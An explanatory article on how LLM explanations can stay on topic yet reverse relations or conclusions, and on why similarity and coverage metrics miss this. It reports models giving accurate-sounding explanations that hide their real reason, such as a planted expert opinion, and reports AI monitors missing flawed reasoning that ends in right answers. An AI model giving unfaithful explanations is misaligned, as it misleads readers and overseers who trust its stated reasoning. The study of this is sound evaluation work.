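# Why topically relevant explanations can hide wrong reasoning

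## How an explanation can have the right topic and the wrong conclusion

Large language models usually give reasons along with their answers. Researchers call this text a rationale, whether the model writes it before the answer (a reasoning trace) or after it (a post-hoc explanation). People read rationales to decide whether to trust an answer, and developers have other models grade them. But a rationale can mention every concept relevant to a question and still get the relations between those concepts backwards, so that it supports the wrong conclusion.

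Bond prices give a compact example. Take a bond with one year left to run, a face value of 100 and a coupon, or fixed interest payment, of 3%. Its holder will receive 103 in a year. While the market interest rate is also 3%, the bond is worth 103/1.03 = 100. If the market rate rises to 5%, a buyer can earn 5% elsewhere, and will pay only

103 / 1.05 = 98.10

for the same 103. The SEC's *Interest rate risk*, a 2013 bulletin from the US securities regulator, works through a longer bond. A 3% Treasury bond with nine years remaining drops from $1,000 to $925 when market rates go from 3% to 4%, because it now competes with new bonds that pay 4%.

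Suppose someone asks a model what the rise to 5% does to the price of the one-year bond. A correct explanation might run:

> New bonds now pay 5%, while this one still pays a 3% coupon. The gap makes the old bond less attractive to buyers, so its price falls.

Now change two words:

> New bonds now pay 5%, while this one still pays a 3% coupon. The gap makes the old bond more attractive to buyers, so its price rises.

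The altered text is a reversed explanation, which is a correct explanation with a relation or conclusion reversed. The correct and reversed explanations are alike in topic, length and style, and together they form a matched reversal pair.

A text like this contains concepts (the market rate, the coupon, the bond's appeal to buyers, its price), relations between them (a higher market rate lowers the appeal, and lower appeal lowers the price), and a conclusion. The two bond texts contain the same concepts, so any score that rewards an explanation for its concepts, as many text scores do, will rate them about equally. *ExCritique* (2026), which presents an interface for evaluating AI-generated explanations, includes an example. A model had to name the relationship between a cow and a sheep, and it answered symbiosis when the right answer was competition. A score for concepts gave the explanation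 full credit because it had identified the cow and the sheep.

### Four failures that stay on topic

The most obvious failure is a reversed relation, as in the altered bond text. A model can make this error even after finding the correct relation. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) reports that a model asked how A relates to B may first work out how B relates to A, then swap the names in its final answer without reversing the relation. "B came before A" becomes "A came before B", so the answer has the right events in the wrong order.

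In another kind of failure, the reasoning is sound but the conclusion contradicts it, as in "The old bond is less attractive, so buyers will pay less for it, and therefore its price rises." *AutoRubric* (2025) gives real examples from MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images, in which the stated answer differs from the one the reasoning supports. How common this is depends heavily on the task. *CORA* (2026) found mismatches between reasoning and answer across models that work with images. They were more common on mathematics and visual puzzles than on simple perception, and often increased during training. When there was a mismatch, the final answer was right more often than the one the reasoning implied. A reader who finds a contradiction therefore knows that something is wrong, but not which half to believe. A careful reader can find this kind of error without knowing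 any finance, because both halves are on the page, whereas catching a reversed relation requires knowing which way the relation goes.

Reversals can also cancel out, so that an explanation reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning. In the bond explanation, the market rate has a negative effect on the bond's appeal, and appeal has a positive effect on price, so the rate has a negative effect on price. Reversing one of these signs flips the conclusion, but reversing both makes it correct again: "Higher rates make the old bond more attractive, so holders rush to sell into the demand and push the price down." A reader who checks only the answer won't notice the errors. In a chain of any length, an even number of reversals leaves the final direction unchanged.

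Flawed reasoning that leads to a right answer is hard to catch, even for a checker who looks for it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested eight AI monitors, models whose job was to flag flawed reasoning, both with and without the correct answer. When the reasoning ended in a wrong answer, monitors that were given the correct one caught 29.9 percentage points more of the flawed traces. When flawed reasoning ended in the right answer, they caught 8.3 points fewer, with a 95% interval from 19.6 fewer to 3.0 more, so there was no sign of a gain. The prompt had told the monitors that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning.

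Strong models have this problem too. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) reports that experts with doctorates examined 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and confirmed that 35.2% used a shortcut instead of a proper method. The researchers deliberately over-sampled solutions that an automatic auditor had flagged, so the ordinary rate is probably lower. Shortcuts are also a broader category than reversed reasons, but the answer hides both in the same way.

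In the last kind of failure, every sentence of the explanation can be true. Suppose the prompt about the bond includes the remark "an expert says the price falls", and the model simply follows the expert but then writes the correct explanation about competing coupons. The explanation describes the bond market accurately but gives the wrong reason for the model's answer. If the expert had said the price rises, the model would have said so too. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports a similar result from experiments. A planted expert opinion raised the rate of a particular wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points, yet on three of the four models, at most 1.8% of the explanations attributed the answer to that opinion.

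### Relevance, plausibility, faithfulness and correctness

These failures call for separate words, since "a good explanation" can mean at least four things.

An explanation is topically relevant if it mentions the concepts that bear on the question, whatever it says about them. It is correct if its claims are true and its conclusion follows from them. Both bond texts are relevant, but only the original is correct. A relevant explanation can be incorrect because it gets the direction of a factor's effect wrong, for example by saying that the factor raises an outcome it lowers, or supports a conclusion it counts against.

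Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader or to an AI judge, a model that grades the output of other models. Faithfulness is whether the explanation describes what actually produced the model's answer. The usual reference for this distinction is Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They took the terms from earlier work and criticized other researchers for conflating them. In one of their examples, a courtroom judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case. They also argue that human ratings, which measure plausibility, cannot measure faithfulness, because a person who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation.

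*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) uses two extreme cases to show the difference between faithfulness and plausibility. A printout of all the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. Asking the audience how they would decide the question, then presenting their reasons as the model's, would produce an entirely plausible explanation that had nothing to do with the model. Lyu and colleagues add that the field has no agreed formal definition of faithfulness, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring it as an open problem.

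Plausibility and correctness are also separate. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing "regardless of whether the model was correct". The two can still go together, as they do in a system Jacovi and Goldberg invented. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users learn to trust the more plausible highlights and make better decisions, although none of the highlights reflect what the model did. So an unfaithful explanation can be useful if its appearance correlates with whether the answer is right.

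Sorted by these properties, the four failures look like this:

| Failure | On topic | Relations right | Conclusion right | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed relation | yes | no | no | possibly |
| Conclusion contradicts sound reasoning | yes | yes | no | doubtful |
| Right answer for a reversed reason | yes | no | yes | possibly |
| True account, not the model's reason | yes | yes | yes | no |

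Some entries are marked "possibly" because a model that really did reason backwards to a higher bond price, and wrote down each step, has given a faithful explanation. Its faithfulness would help a reader find the error, but it would not improve the answer.

### The tempting argument from relevance

Why should anyone take relevance as a sign that the answer is right? The inference is seldom written out, but it seems to go like this:

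1. The explanation names the right considerations.
2. A system that had reasoned wrongly would probably not have named them.
3. So the conclusion is probably right.

This argument works fairly well for students. Someone who has not done the reading usually cannot come up with the terms "coupon" and "market rate", so using them is evidence that a student has studied, and a student who has studied is more likely to have the right answer. The reader can also check premise 1 directly, which may be why it gets most of the attention.

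Premise 2 does nearly all the work, however, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Write C for a correct explanation, W for a wrong one and T for being on topic, and treat C and W as the only possibilities. Then

P(C | T) = P(T | C) P(C) / [P(T | C) P(C) + P(T | W) P(W)].

Suppose that 95% of correct explanations and 90% of wrong ones are on topic, and that a reader initially gives an explanation a 50% chance of being correct. Out of 100 correct and 100 wrong explanations, 95 correct ones and 90 wrong ones would be on topic. Seeing that an explanation is on topic should therefore raise the reader's confidence that it is correct only from 50% to 95/185, or about 51%.

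Strengthening premise 1 would not save the argument, but strengthening premise 2 would. If every correct explanation were on topic, the probability that an on-topic explanation is correct would rise only to 100/190, about 53%. If just 20% of wrong explanations were on topic, it would rise to 95/115, about 83%. This probability depends on the ratio of the two rates, here 0.95/0.90. Because 95% of correct explanations are already on topic, the ratio can rise much only if fewer wrong explanations are on topic.

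The relevance test is more informative when an explanation fails it. With the original figures, 5 correct and 10 wrong explanations are off topic, so an off-topic explanation should lower the reader's belief that it is correct from 50% to 33%. Readers can reasonably require an explanation to be relevant, but relevance is weak evidence that it is correct.

The 90% rate at which wrong explanations stay on topic is an invented figure. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) sorted 100 wrong answers from models trained to write rationales and judged 18 of the rationales off topic because they made sense but missed the key point. In another 2, the conclusion did not match the reasoning. If all 82 that were not judged off topic count as on topic, and the assumed 95% for correct explanations stands, a reader who is 50% confident that an explanation is correct should move to about 54% on seeing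 that it is on topic. The 82% is much closer to 90% than to 20%, although the errors were not a random sample, since models trained without rationales had answered the same questions correctly.

Mathematics gives a similar picture. In *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had experts in mathematics education label each step of model-written solutions for relevance and coherence, and compared those labels with existing ones for correctness. In solutions with a wrong final answer, the steps still scored higher on average for relevance than for correctness. But solutions whose steps were all relevant and coherent were more likely to reach the right answer. Among solutions to grade-school problems that contained at least one invalid step, they did so 52% of the time, against 24% for the rest. Even the solutions that reached the right answer therefore contained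 faulty reasoning. The sample was small, the models were older ones built for mathematics, and "relevant" here meant that a step addressed a necessary part of the solution, a stricter test than mentioning the right concepts.

The question usually supplies the vocabulary a language model needs for its answer. Anyone who asks what a higher market rate does to the price of a 3% bond has already named the rate, the coupon and the price. In the *EconCausal* benchmark (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025), the model receives both the cause and the outcome from a published economic study and only has to predict whether the effect is positive, negative, absent or mixed. The best of 19 models were right about 84% of the time. When the prompt also included a related study whose result differed from the one to be predicted, average accuracy was 44.27%, even though the prompt still contained the right concepts.

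A relevant explanation is strong evidence of a right answer when the rival answers call for different concepts. If the task is to decide whether a text describes an album or a company, an explanation that picks out "recorded" and "tracks" has nearly given the answer. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) measured something similar with the model DeepSeek-R1. A simple word-based classifier identified the words in each text that counted in favour of a label, and Patil calculated the share of those words that the model's explanation mentioned. For sorting entities into types such as albums and companies, the share was 0.515 when the model was right and 0.302 when it was wrong. The gap was smaller for news topics (0.534 against 0.472) and for the sentiment of film reviews (0.277 against 0.212). These are average shares of words, so they cannot be used directly in Bayes'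 rule, but the gap is widest where the topic comes closest to being the answer, as we would expect. In the bond question, the rival answers share all their concepts, so relevance cannot help distinguish between them.

A detail that is hard to produce by accident can also be evidence of correct reasoning. In an explanation of the bond's price, the figure 98.10 is good evidence, unlike the word "coupon". A model that had the direction backwards could still mention the coupon, but it would be unlikely to arrive at 98.10.

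### Separating discrimination from readiness to accept

A reader who falls for the tempting argument will accept most correct explanations and most wrong ones. To describe such a reader one needs two acceptance rates: H, the share of correct items that the reader accepts, and F, the share of wrong items. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, converts the pair into two more useful numbers. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

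d' = z(H) - z(F)

c = -(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, with a share p of the area to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 0.99 and z(0.16) is about -0.99. The first measure, d', is discrimination, or how well the reader tells correct items from wrong ones. It is 0 for a reader who accepts both kinds equally often. The second, c, is the acceptance threshold. It is negative if the reader is generally ready to accept items and positive if the reader is generally reluctant. Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses the meaning of its sign.

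Take a reader who accepts every explanation that is on topic and rejects the rest. With the rates from the Bayes calculation, H is 0.95 and F is 0.90, so

d' = 1.64 - 1.28 = 0.36

c = -(1.64 + 1.28) / 2 = -1.46.

Another reader checks which way the relations go but makes some mistakes, accepting 84% of the correct explanations and 16% of the wrong ones. That reader's d' is 1.99 and c is 0. A researcher who recorded only how often each reader accepted a correct explanation would prefer the reader who looks at the topic, because that reader accepts 95% of them rather than 84%.

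The threshold can also change while discrimination stays the same. In Stanislaw and Todorov's illustration, H is 0.9332 and F is 0.3085, which gives a d' of 2.00 and a c of -0.50. A reader with these rates accepts more correct items than the reader who checks direction, and almost twice as many wrong ones, but is no better at telling correct from wrong. Human studies of AI explanations need to separate threshold from discrimination, because an explanation that makes people accept more of everything will look helpful whenever the AI is right.

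The measures separate cleanly only if the reader's impressions of correct and wrong items both follow normal curves with the same spread, and a set of yes-or-no verdicts is not enough to check this. The formulas also fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. A common correction replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n - 0.5)/n, where n is the number of items of that kind. If a reader accepts none of 20 wrong explanations, F becomes 0.025. With so few items, the correction strongly affects d', so small studies should also report the raw acceptance rates.

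## Topical relevance: what similarity and coverage scores measure

Developers with thousands of explanations to grade rarely have time to read them all, so they use automatic scores. Common scores compare an explanation with something developers already trust, such as a reference text, the words annotators marked as evidence, or a list of concepts a good explanation should mention. These scores measure topical relevance reasonably well, but the bond example shows that they depend little on direction, and tests on real sentences mostly show the same thing.

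### Word overlap

The oldest scores count shared words. ROUGE, a family of scores for grading summaries, measures how much of a reference text reappears in the graded text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formulas for two versions:

ROUGE-N = (n-grams of the reference that also occur in the graded text) / (n-grams in the reference)

ROUGE-L = (length of the longest common subsequence) / (words in the reference)

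An n-gram is a run of n neighbouring words. The longest common subsequence is the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

The correct bond explanation, used as the reference, has 27 words, and the reversed explanation differs in two of them. ROUGE-1 is therefore 25/27, or 0.93. The two changes break three of the 26 pairs of neighbouring words, so ROUGE-2 is 23/26, or 0.88. BLEU, a score from machine translation, instead measures the shares of the graded text's one- to four-word runs that occur in the reference. It combines these shares and applies a penalty for brevity. The formula in *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek, 2026) gives the reversed explanation a BLEU score of 0.86.

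Now compare a correct explanation in different words:

> Investors can earn 5% elsewhere, so they will only take an asset that pays 3% at a discount.

| Explanation | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed, same wording | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Correct, new wording | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

Ranking the two explanations by these scores would put the wrong one first. Changing a word or two can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can preserve the meaning and replace nearly every word.

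Swapping two names is even harder to detect by counting words. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (Makaiová, Fajčík and Jarolím, 2025) uses the reference sentence "The cat sat on a mat". Word-overlap metrics typically score "The mat sat on a cat" higher than "My cat sat on a rug". ROUGE-1 gives the first sentence 6/6 and the second 4/6, while ROUGE-L, which depends on word order, gives both 4/6. Similarly, if the reference says "B causes A", an explanation that says "A causes B" gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score of 1.

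### Embedding similarity

Embedding scores cope better with paraphrase. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a word or a text, and words or texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings u and v is by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A developer can compute it once for two whole texts, or token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. BERTScore takes the second route. Each token in the reference looks for its closest match in the graded text, and the average of these best cosines is the recall, R. Matching in the other direction gives the precision, P. For a reference with tokens x₁ to xₘ and a graded text with tokens y₁ to yₙ,

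R = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose an explanation has 20 tokens and every one finds a match at 0.98, so that the score is 0.980. Then someone reverses one word. The other 19 tokens still match at 0.98 and the reversed word matches at 0.90, which gives

(19 × 0.98 + 0.90) / 20 = 19.52 / 20 = 0.976.

These cosines are invented, but a high value for a pair of opposites is realistic. BERTScore's embeddings depend on a word's surroundings, and "less" and "more" have the same surroundings in the two bond texts. With two changed words out of 27, the reversed bond explanation would score 0.974.

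Averaging hides the reversed word more than the choice of 0.90 does. Even if that word had a cosine of 0 with every token it was compared with, the 20-token text would still score 0.931. One word also matters less in a longer explanation. At a cosine of 0.90, the same reversal in a 200-token text would lower the score by 0.0004.

Two common adjustments don't help much. The first gives rare tokens more weight, but "not", "more" and "less" are among the most common words in English. If the reversed word had a quarter of the weight of the others, the score would fall only to 0.979. The second, which *COMPASS* (2026) describes, rescales scores against a baseline computed from a large body of text. With a baseline of 0.85, the scores of 0.980 and 0.976 become 0.867 and 0.840. Rescaling widens every gap between scores by the same factor, so the ranking of explanations doesn't change.

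Systems that answer from retrieved documents often come with a further embedding score, called answer relevance or answer relevancy. It comes from *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), a set of metrics for such systems. A language model reads the answer and writes n questions that the answer could be responding to. An embedding model then compares each of these questions, qᵢ, with the question the user really asked, q:

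AR = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(q, qᵢ)

A model might write the question "What happens to the price of a 3% bond when new bonds pay 5%?" from the correct bond explanation. It could write exactly the same question from the reversed explanation, since both texts answer it, and the two explanations would then get identical scores. Es and colleagues designed the score to penalize incomplete or padded answers, and they state that it "does not take into account factuality". *ragR* (2026), a package for the programming language R, still computes answer relevance as a mean cosine, so a high value does not show that an answer is right.

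### Tests with negated and reversed sentences

Researchers have known for years that similarity scores barely react to negation. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) reports results on DEMETR, a benchmark that adds deliberate errors to translations and measures how far a score falls after each kind of error. For BLEURT-20, a metric trained on human ratings, the sensitivity was 0.81 when an unrelated translation replaced the right one and 0.15 when the error was a negation. For cosine similarity with MPNet, a sentence-embedding model, it was 0.98 and 0.14. The best result on negation in the original DEMETR test was BERTScore's, at 0.21. These models are now old, so the figures don't describe current ones.

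Newer embedding models still have this problem. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) took sentence pairs from STSB, a benchmark with human similarity ratings, and used an automatic tool to negate the first sentence of each pair. Cao then checked whether embedding models placed the original first sentence closer to its negation or to its partner. For pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the partner was closer in 77.25% of cases, so the models failed to place it closer in more than a fifth. For pairs rated as very dissimilar, the negation was closer in 99.27% of cases on average. This is weaker evidence of a problem, because a sentence arguably does have more in common with its negation than with a sentence about something else.

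One of Cao's examples compares "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase that people rated 0.96 for similarity. Eight of nine embedding models placed the original closer to its negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) has a similar example with the embedding model SONAR. Adding "very well" to a long sentence about grants gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

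These comparisons, however, confound meaning with wording, because a negated sentence keeps nearly all the words of the original and a paraphrase keeps few. A model could therefore register negation well and still place the paraphrase further from the original, because more of its words changed. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, separated the two effects by giving each original sentence four variants. Two kept its decision and two reversed it, and in each pair one variant was close to the original in wording and the other distant. Frias tested nine setups built from seven embedding models on two tasks and reported the results as AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning gets a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen pair with opposite meanings. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 0 means that the same-meaning pair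 always scores lower.

Frias compared reversals in close wording with faithful versions in distant wording, as people would naturally write them. AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of setup and task, and at most 0.04 in the rest. With wording balanced, AUROC ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. When reversals and paraphrases both kept most of the original words, the two strongest setups reached between 0.79 and 0.90. Scores from some embedding models therefore reflect a reversal, but in ordinary text the effect of wording can outweigh it.

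Right and wrong explanations from a model usually both differ from the reference in wording, by varying amounts, and the wrong ones are seldom two-word edits of it. A single cut-off on the score therefore has to work for both close and distant texts. In Frias's data, the best cut-offs for these two groups differed by 0.11 to 0.56.

Frias also tested scores as developers use them. LlamaIndex, a popular toolkit for building AI applications, includes an answer grader that accepts an answer when its cosine with a reference answer reaches 0.8. Across the nine setups, the grader accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, and its acceptance rate for correct answers was only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points higher. In another system, a check was supposed to flag any rewrite that changed the meaning of an instruction. It flagged none of 56 such rewrites and none of 15 faithful ones, so H and F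 were both 1. It passed one rewrite that changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug", at a cosine of 0.96. The test sets had only ten pairs in each category, generated by one model and labelled by one annotator, so the exact figures may not carry over to other text.

Information about negation is often present in the embeddings, but the cosine makes little use of it. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined a model that matches text with images. Adding "not" to a concept shifted its embedding by about 31% of the embedding's length, and in a fairly consistent direction. For two embeddings of length 1, the cosine is 1 minus half the squared distance between them, so a shift of 0.31 still leaves it at

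1 - 0.31² / 2 = 0.95.

Models that match text with sound show a similar pattern. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found that moving a negation from one sound to another changed a query's embedding less than replacing one of the sounds. For the model WAVE-7B, the query's embeddings before and after such a move had a similarity of 0.90. The embeddings depended more on which sounds a query mentioned than on which one it excluded, and the model still ranked recordings that contained the excluded sound above those that didn't.

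### Overlap with marked evidence

Some other scores don't need a reference explanation. In 2020, DeYoung and colleagues released ERASER, a benchmark that uses datasets in which people had marked the words that justify each label. A model has to give a label and highlight its evidence, and the benchmark compares the highlighted words with the marked ones. Precision is the share of highlighted words that people also marked, recall is the share of marked words that the model highlighted, and F1 combines the two as BERTScore's F does.

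For the bond, the input might be: "A bond with one year left pays a 3% coupon. The market rate rises from 3% to 5%. Does its price rise or fall?" An annotator marks "3% coupon" and "rate rises from 3% to 5%", eight words in all. A model that highlights all of these words except "from" has a precision of 1, a recall of 7/8 and an F1 of 0.93. These scores are the same whether the model then answers "fall" or "rise".

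The same passage can be marked as evidence for opposite labels, because the marking shows which text is relevant but not whether it confirms or refutes the claim. Anyone checking "the price falls" or "the price rises" would need the same words. Fact-checking data contain many such pairs. Anschütz and colleagues took training data from a collection that pairs claims from Wikipedia with refutations, often made by negating the claim or replacing a word with its opposite. They kept 14,970 pairs after removing those that differed too much in wording. A passage that confirms one claim in such a pair will usually refute the other, so an annotator could mark identical words as evidence for both "supported" and "refuted".

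ERASER also reports label accuracy, which drops when the conclusion is wrong. But a model that reaches the right label through two reversals that cancel out can still have perfect accuracy and perfect evidence overlap.

### Coverage of required concepts

The simplest score of all is a checklist. If K is the set of concepts that an explanation should mention and M is the set it does mention, then

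coverage = |K ∩ M| / |K|.

For the bond, K might contain the market rate, the coupon, the bond's appeal to buyers and its price. The correct and reversed explanations both mention all four, so each has a coverage of 4/4 = 1. Reversing relations can't lower this score as long as the text still mentions every concept. If K required "price falls" instead of "price", the reversed explanation would miss that item and its coverage would drop to 3/4.

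A more elaborate version weights each concept by its importance to a model's prediction. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, built a system that predicts whether patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital and then explains the prediction in prose. They used SHAP, a method that gives each factor a number for its contribution to a prediction. The number, φ, is positive if the factor raised the predicted risk and negative if it lowered it. Their coverage score is

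Σ |φⱼ| over the main factors that the text mentions / Σ |φⱼ| over all the main factors.

The absolute value bars around φ remove its sign. Suppose that poor kidney function contributes +0.3 to a patient's predicted risk and good blood pressure contributes -0.1. A text that mentions both factors scores (0.3 + 0.1)/(0.3 + 0.1) = 1. It would get the same score if it said that poor kidney function lowered the risk and good blood pressure raised it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe the average score in *NEURON*, 0.942, as high coverage of the factors behind the prediction. That description is accurate, but the average would be just as high if the texts had every direction backwards.

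A separate completeness score covers direction. It counts a factor only if the text gives its name, its value and the right direction of its effect, and the average was 0.718. The difference between 0.942 and 0.718 does not measure how often the directions were wrong, because the completeness score counts all factors equally instead of weighting them, and a missing value lowers the score as much as a reversed direction. The published results don't report sign accuracy, the share of correct directions, separately. Ordinary program code worked out each direction from the sign of φ and put it in the language model's prompt, so a model that had to find the directions itself might do worse.

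### What these scores catch, and metrics trained on entailment

Similarity and coverage scores are still useful for detecting explanations that are off topic. An explanation of how supermarkets print coupons would mention at most one of the four bond concepts, and the DEMETR figures for unrelated translations show that embedding scores also react strongly to a change of subject. The scores also agree with human readers well above chance. *SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025) compared five commercial embedding models with word-overlap scores on summaries that people had rated. When the best embedding model was used to pick the summary more similar to the source text from each pair, the pick matched the human preference 71.4% of the time.

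In the same data, that model's similarity scores correlated more strongly with human ratings of coverage (0.38) than with ratings of accuracy (0.26). The same was true of the other four embedding models. The two values are the figures in *SAGE* converted back to ordinary correlations.

For search, placing a sentence close to its negation may even be useful, because someone who asks whether higher rates lower bond prices should find texts on both sides. Anschütz and colleagues trained MPNet to separate negated sentences from paraphrases, which raised its sensitivity to negation from 0.14 to 0.65. But its average score on retrieval tasks fell from 43.10 to 36.12. One of the largest losses, from 46.52 to 19.51, was on ArguAna, where the task is to find the best counterargument to a given text. They also trained a small version of BLEURT, which reached a sensitivity of 0.93 to negation. The training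 carried over in part to opposites such as "rise" and "fall", for which the two trained models had sensitivities of 0.24 and 0.38, but it did little for altered numbers, for which they had sensitivities of 0.02 and 0.09.

Entailment models test direction more explicitly, by classifying whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Given the correct bond explanation as the first text, such a model should classify "its price rises" as a contradiction, however many words the two texts share. *Ragas* includes a similar check alongside answer relevance. A language model splits an answer into statements and judges whether the retrieved documents support each one. *Ragas* calls the share of supported statements faithfulness, but the score measures agreement with the documents, not how the model reached its answer. If the documents give the two interest rates and explain why old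 bonds lose value when rates rise, they support all four statements in the correct bond explanation. They support only the two statements about interest payments in the reversed explanation, so its score is 0.5.

In a test with questions on 50 Wikipedia pages, this check picked the same answer as human annotators 95% of the time. However, the rival answers came from a model that had not seen the page, so the test did not cover reversals. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) also provides only indirect evidence. It compared seven ways of grading answers with human verdicts on 450 answers. AI judges and AlignScore, a metric trained partly on entailment data, matched the human verdicts best, while most word-overlap and embedding scores matched them poorly.

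An entailment model did less well on rewrites that deliberately changed the meaning. Frias used one to tell such rewrites from faithful ones. Its AUROC was 0.831 on the first set of sentences, which alone would have suggested that the problem was largely solved. On a second set, written in a separate session, it fell to 0.533, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.71. The second set had only 30 altered and 10 faithful rewrites, so the true figure could be well above chance or below it.

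## Direction: naming the right factor and reversing its effect

Checking direction in free text requires another model's judgement, which can be wrong. Some explanations, however, can be checked against known values. When a bank uses a statistical model to score loan applications, software can calculate how much each factor raised or lowered an applicant's score. A language model can then turn this table into prose for the applicant. Researchers can count the reversals by comparing each direction in the prose with the sign in the table.

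### A table of signed contributions

Most of this research uses SHAP, the method behind the heart-failure explanations in *NEURON*. As an invented example, a model predicts whether a student will pass a course. Given no information about a student, it predicts a 0.60 chance of passing, the average for all students. For a student with three past failures, ten hours of study a week and 12 absences, it predicts 0.40. SHAP divides the difference of -0.20 among the three factors.

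A factor's effect can depend on which other factors the model already knows. Suppose that the study hours raise the prediction by 0.12 if the model doesn't yet know about the past failures, but by only 0.06 if it does. SHAP averages over every order in which the model could learn the factors. Three factors have six possible orders, and study hours come before past failures in half of them, so

φ(study hours) = (3 × 0.12 + 3 × 0.06) / 6 = +0.09.

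The full table might be:

| Factor | Value | Contribution | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past failures | 3 | -0.24 | 1 |
| Weekly study hours | 10 | +0.09 | 2 |
| Absences | 12 | -0.05 | 3 |

The contributions account for the whole prediction: 0.60 - 0.24 + 0.09 - 0.05 = 0.40. Now suppose a language model explains it like this:

> The student has a 40% chance of passing, mainly because of three past failures. Studying ten hours a week lowers the chance further, since it suggests difficulty with the material. Twelve absences lower it slightly more.

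This explanation mentions every factor, so its coverage is perfect, but it reverses the effect of study hours and gives a reason that makes the reversal sound sensible.

*How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) scores such texts, which it calls narratives, in three ways. Rank accuracy is the share of factors that the narrative ranks correctly by importance. Sign accuracy is the share whose direction matches the table, and value accuracy is the share of stated input values that are right. Each measure leaves out factors for which the narrative doesn't give the relevant rank, direction or value. The student narrative scores 3/3 for rank and value accuracy and 2/3 for sign accuracy.

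Papers in this field call agreement with the SHAP table "faithfulness". This is narrower than describing what produced a prediction, because it takes the table as given, and SHAP has critics. The table also describes the statistical model, not the world, so if the model has learned that students without family support pass more often, a correct narrative has to state that the lack of support raised the prediction.

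### How often language models reverse a direction

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on each of three public datasets. The forests predicted whether a football team would have the man of the match, whether a credit applicant was a good risk, and whether a student would pass. For 20 cases per dataset, the researchers gave four language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large) the SHAP values of the four most important factors in each case and asked each model to write a narrative of about ten sentences.

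GPT-4o then extracted each factor's rank, direction and value from the narratives, for comparison with the table. To test this step, the researchers gave it 60 narratives written from shuffled tables, and it found errors in all of them. It also flagged 8 of 60 narratives that the researchers had written themselves, and 7 of those did contain mistakes or ambiguous wording.

The ranges below cover all four models and four repeated runs:

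| Narratives | Rank accuracy | Sign accuracy | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, true tables | 0.82–0.98 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Researchers, true tables | 0.94–0.97 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.93–0.95 |
| Models, reversed tables | 0.01–0.06 | 0.15–0.31 | 0.98–0.99 |

With true tables, the models were about as accurate on direction as the researchers. A sign accuracy of 0.96 still means one reversed direction for every 25 factors, or about one for every six narratives of this length. Accuracy also depended on the instructions. With a shorter prompt that contained the same data but gave less guidance on what to emphasize, the models' average sign accuracy was between 0.77 and 0.92.

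For the last row, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues flipped the sign of every contribution and reversed the order of importance, but kept the input values. A reversed table could imply that scoring five goals made a team less likely to have the man of the match. They scored the narratives against the original tables, so a model that copied the reversed table perfectly would have a sign accuracy of 0. A model that miscopied 4% of the signs, about the highest error rate with true tables, would restore 4% of the original directions by accident. The models restored between 15% and 31%.

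In the same experiment, similarity scores again depended little on direction. Narratives from true tables had an average cosine similarity of about 0.92 to 0.93 with the researchers' own. Narratives from reversed tables got most of the directions wrong, but their average was at most 0.011 lower.

### Copying errors, common sense and the stated outcome

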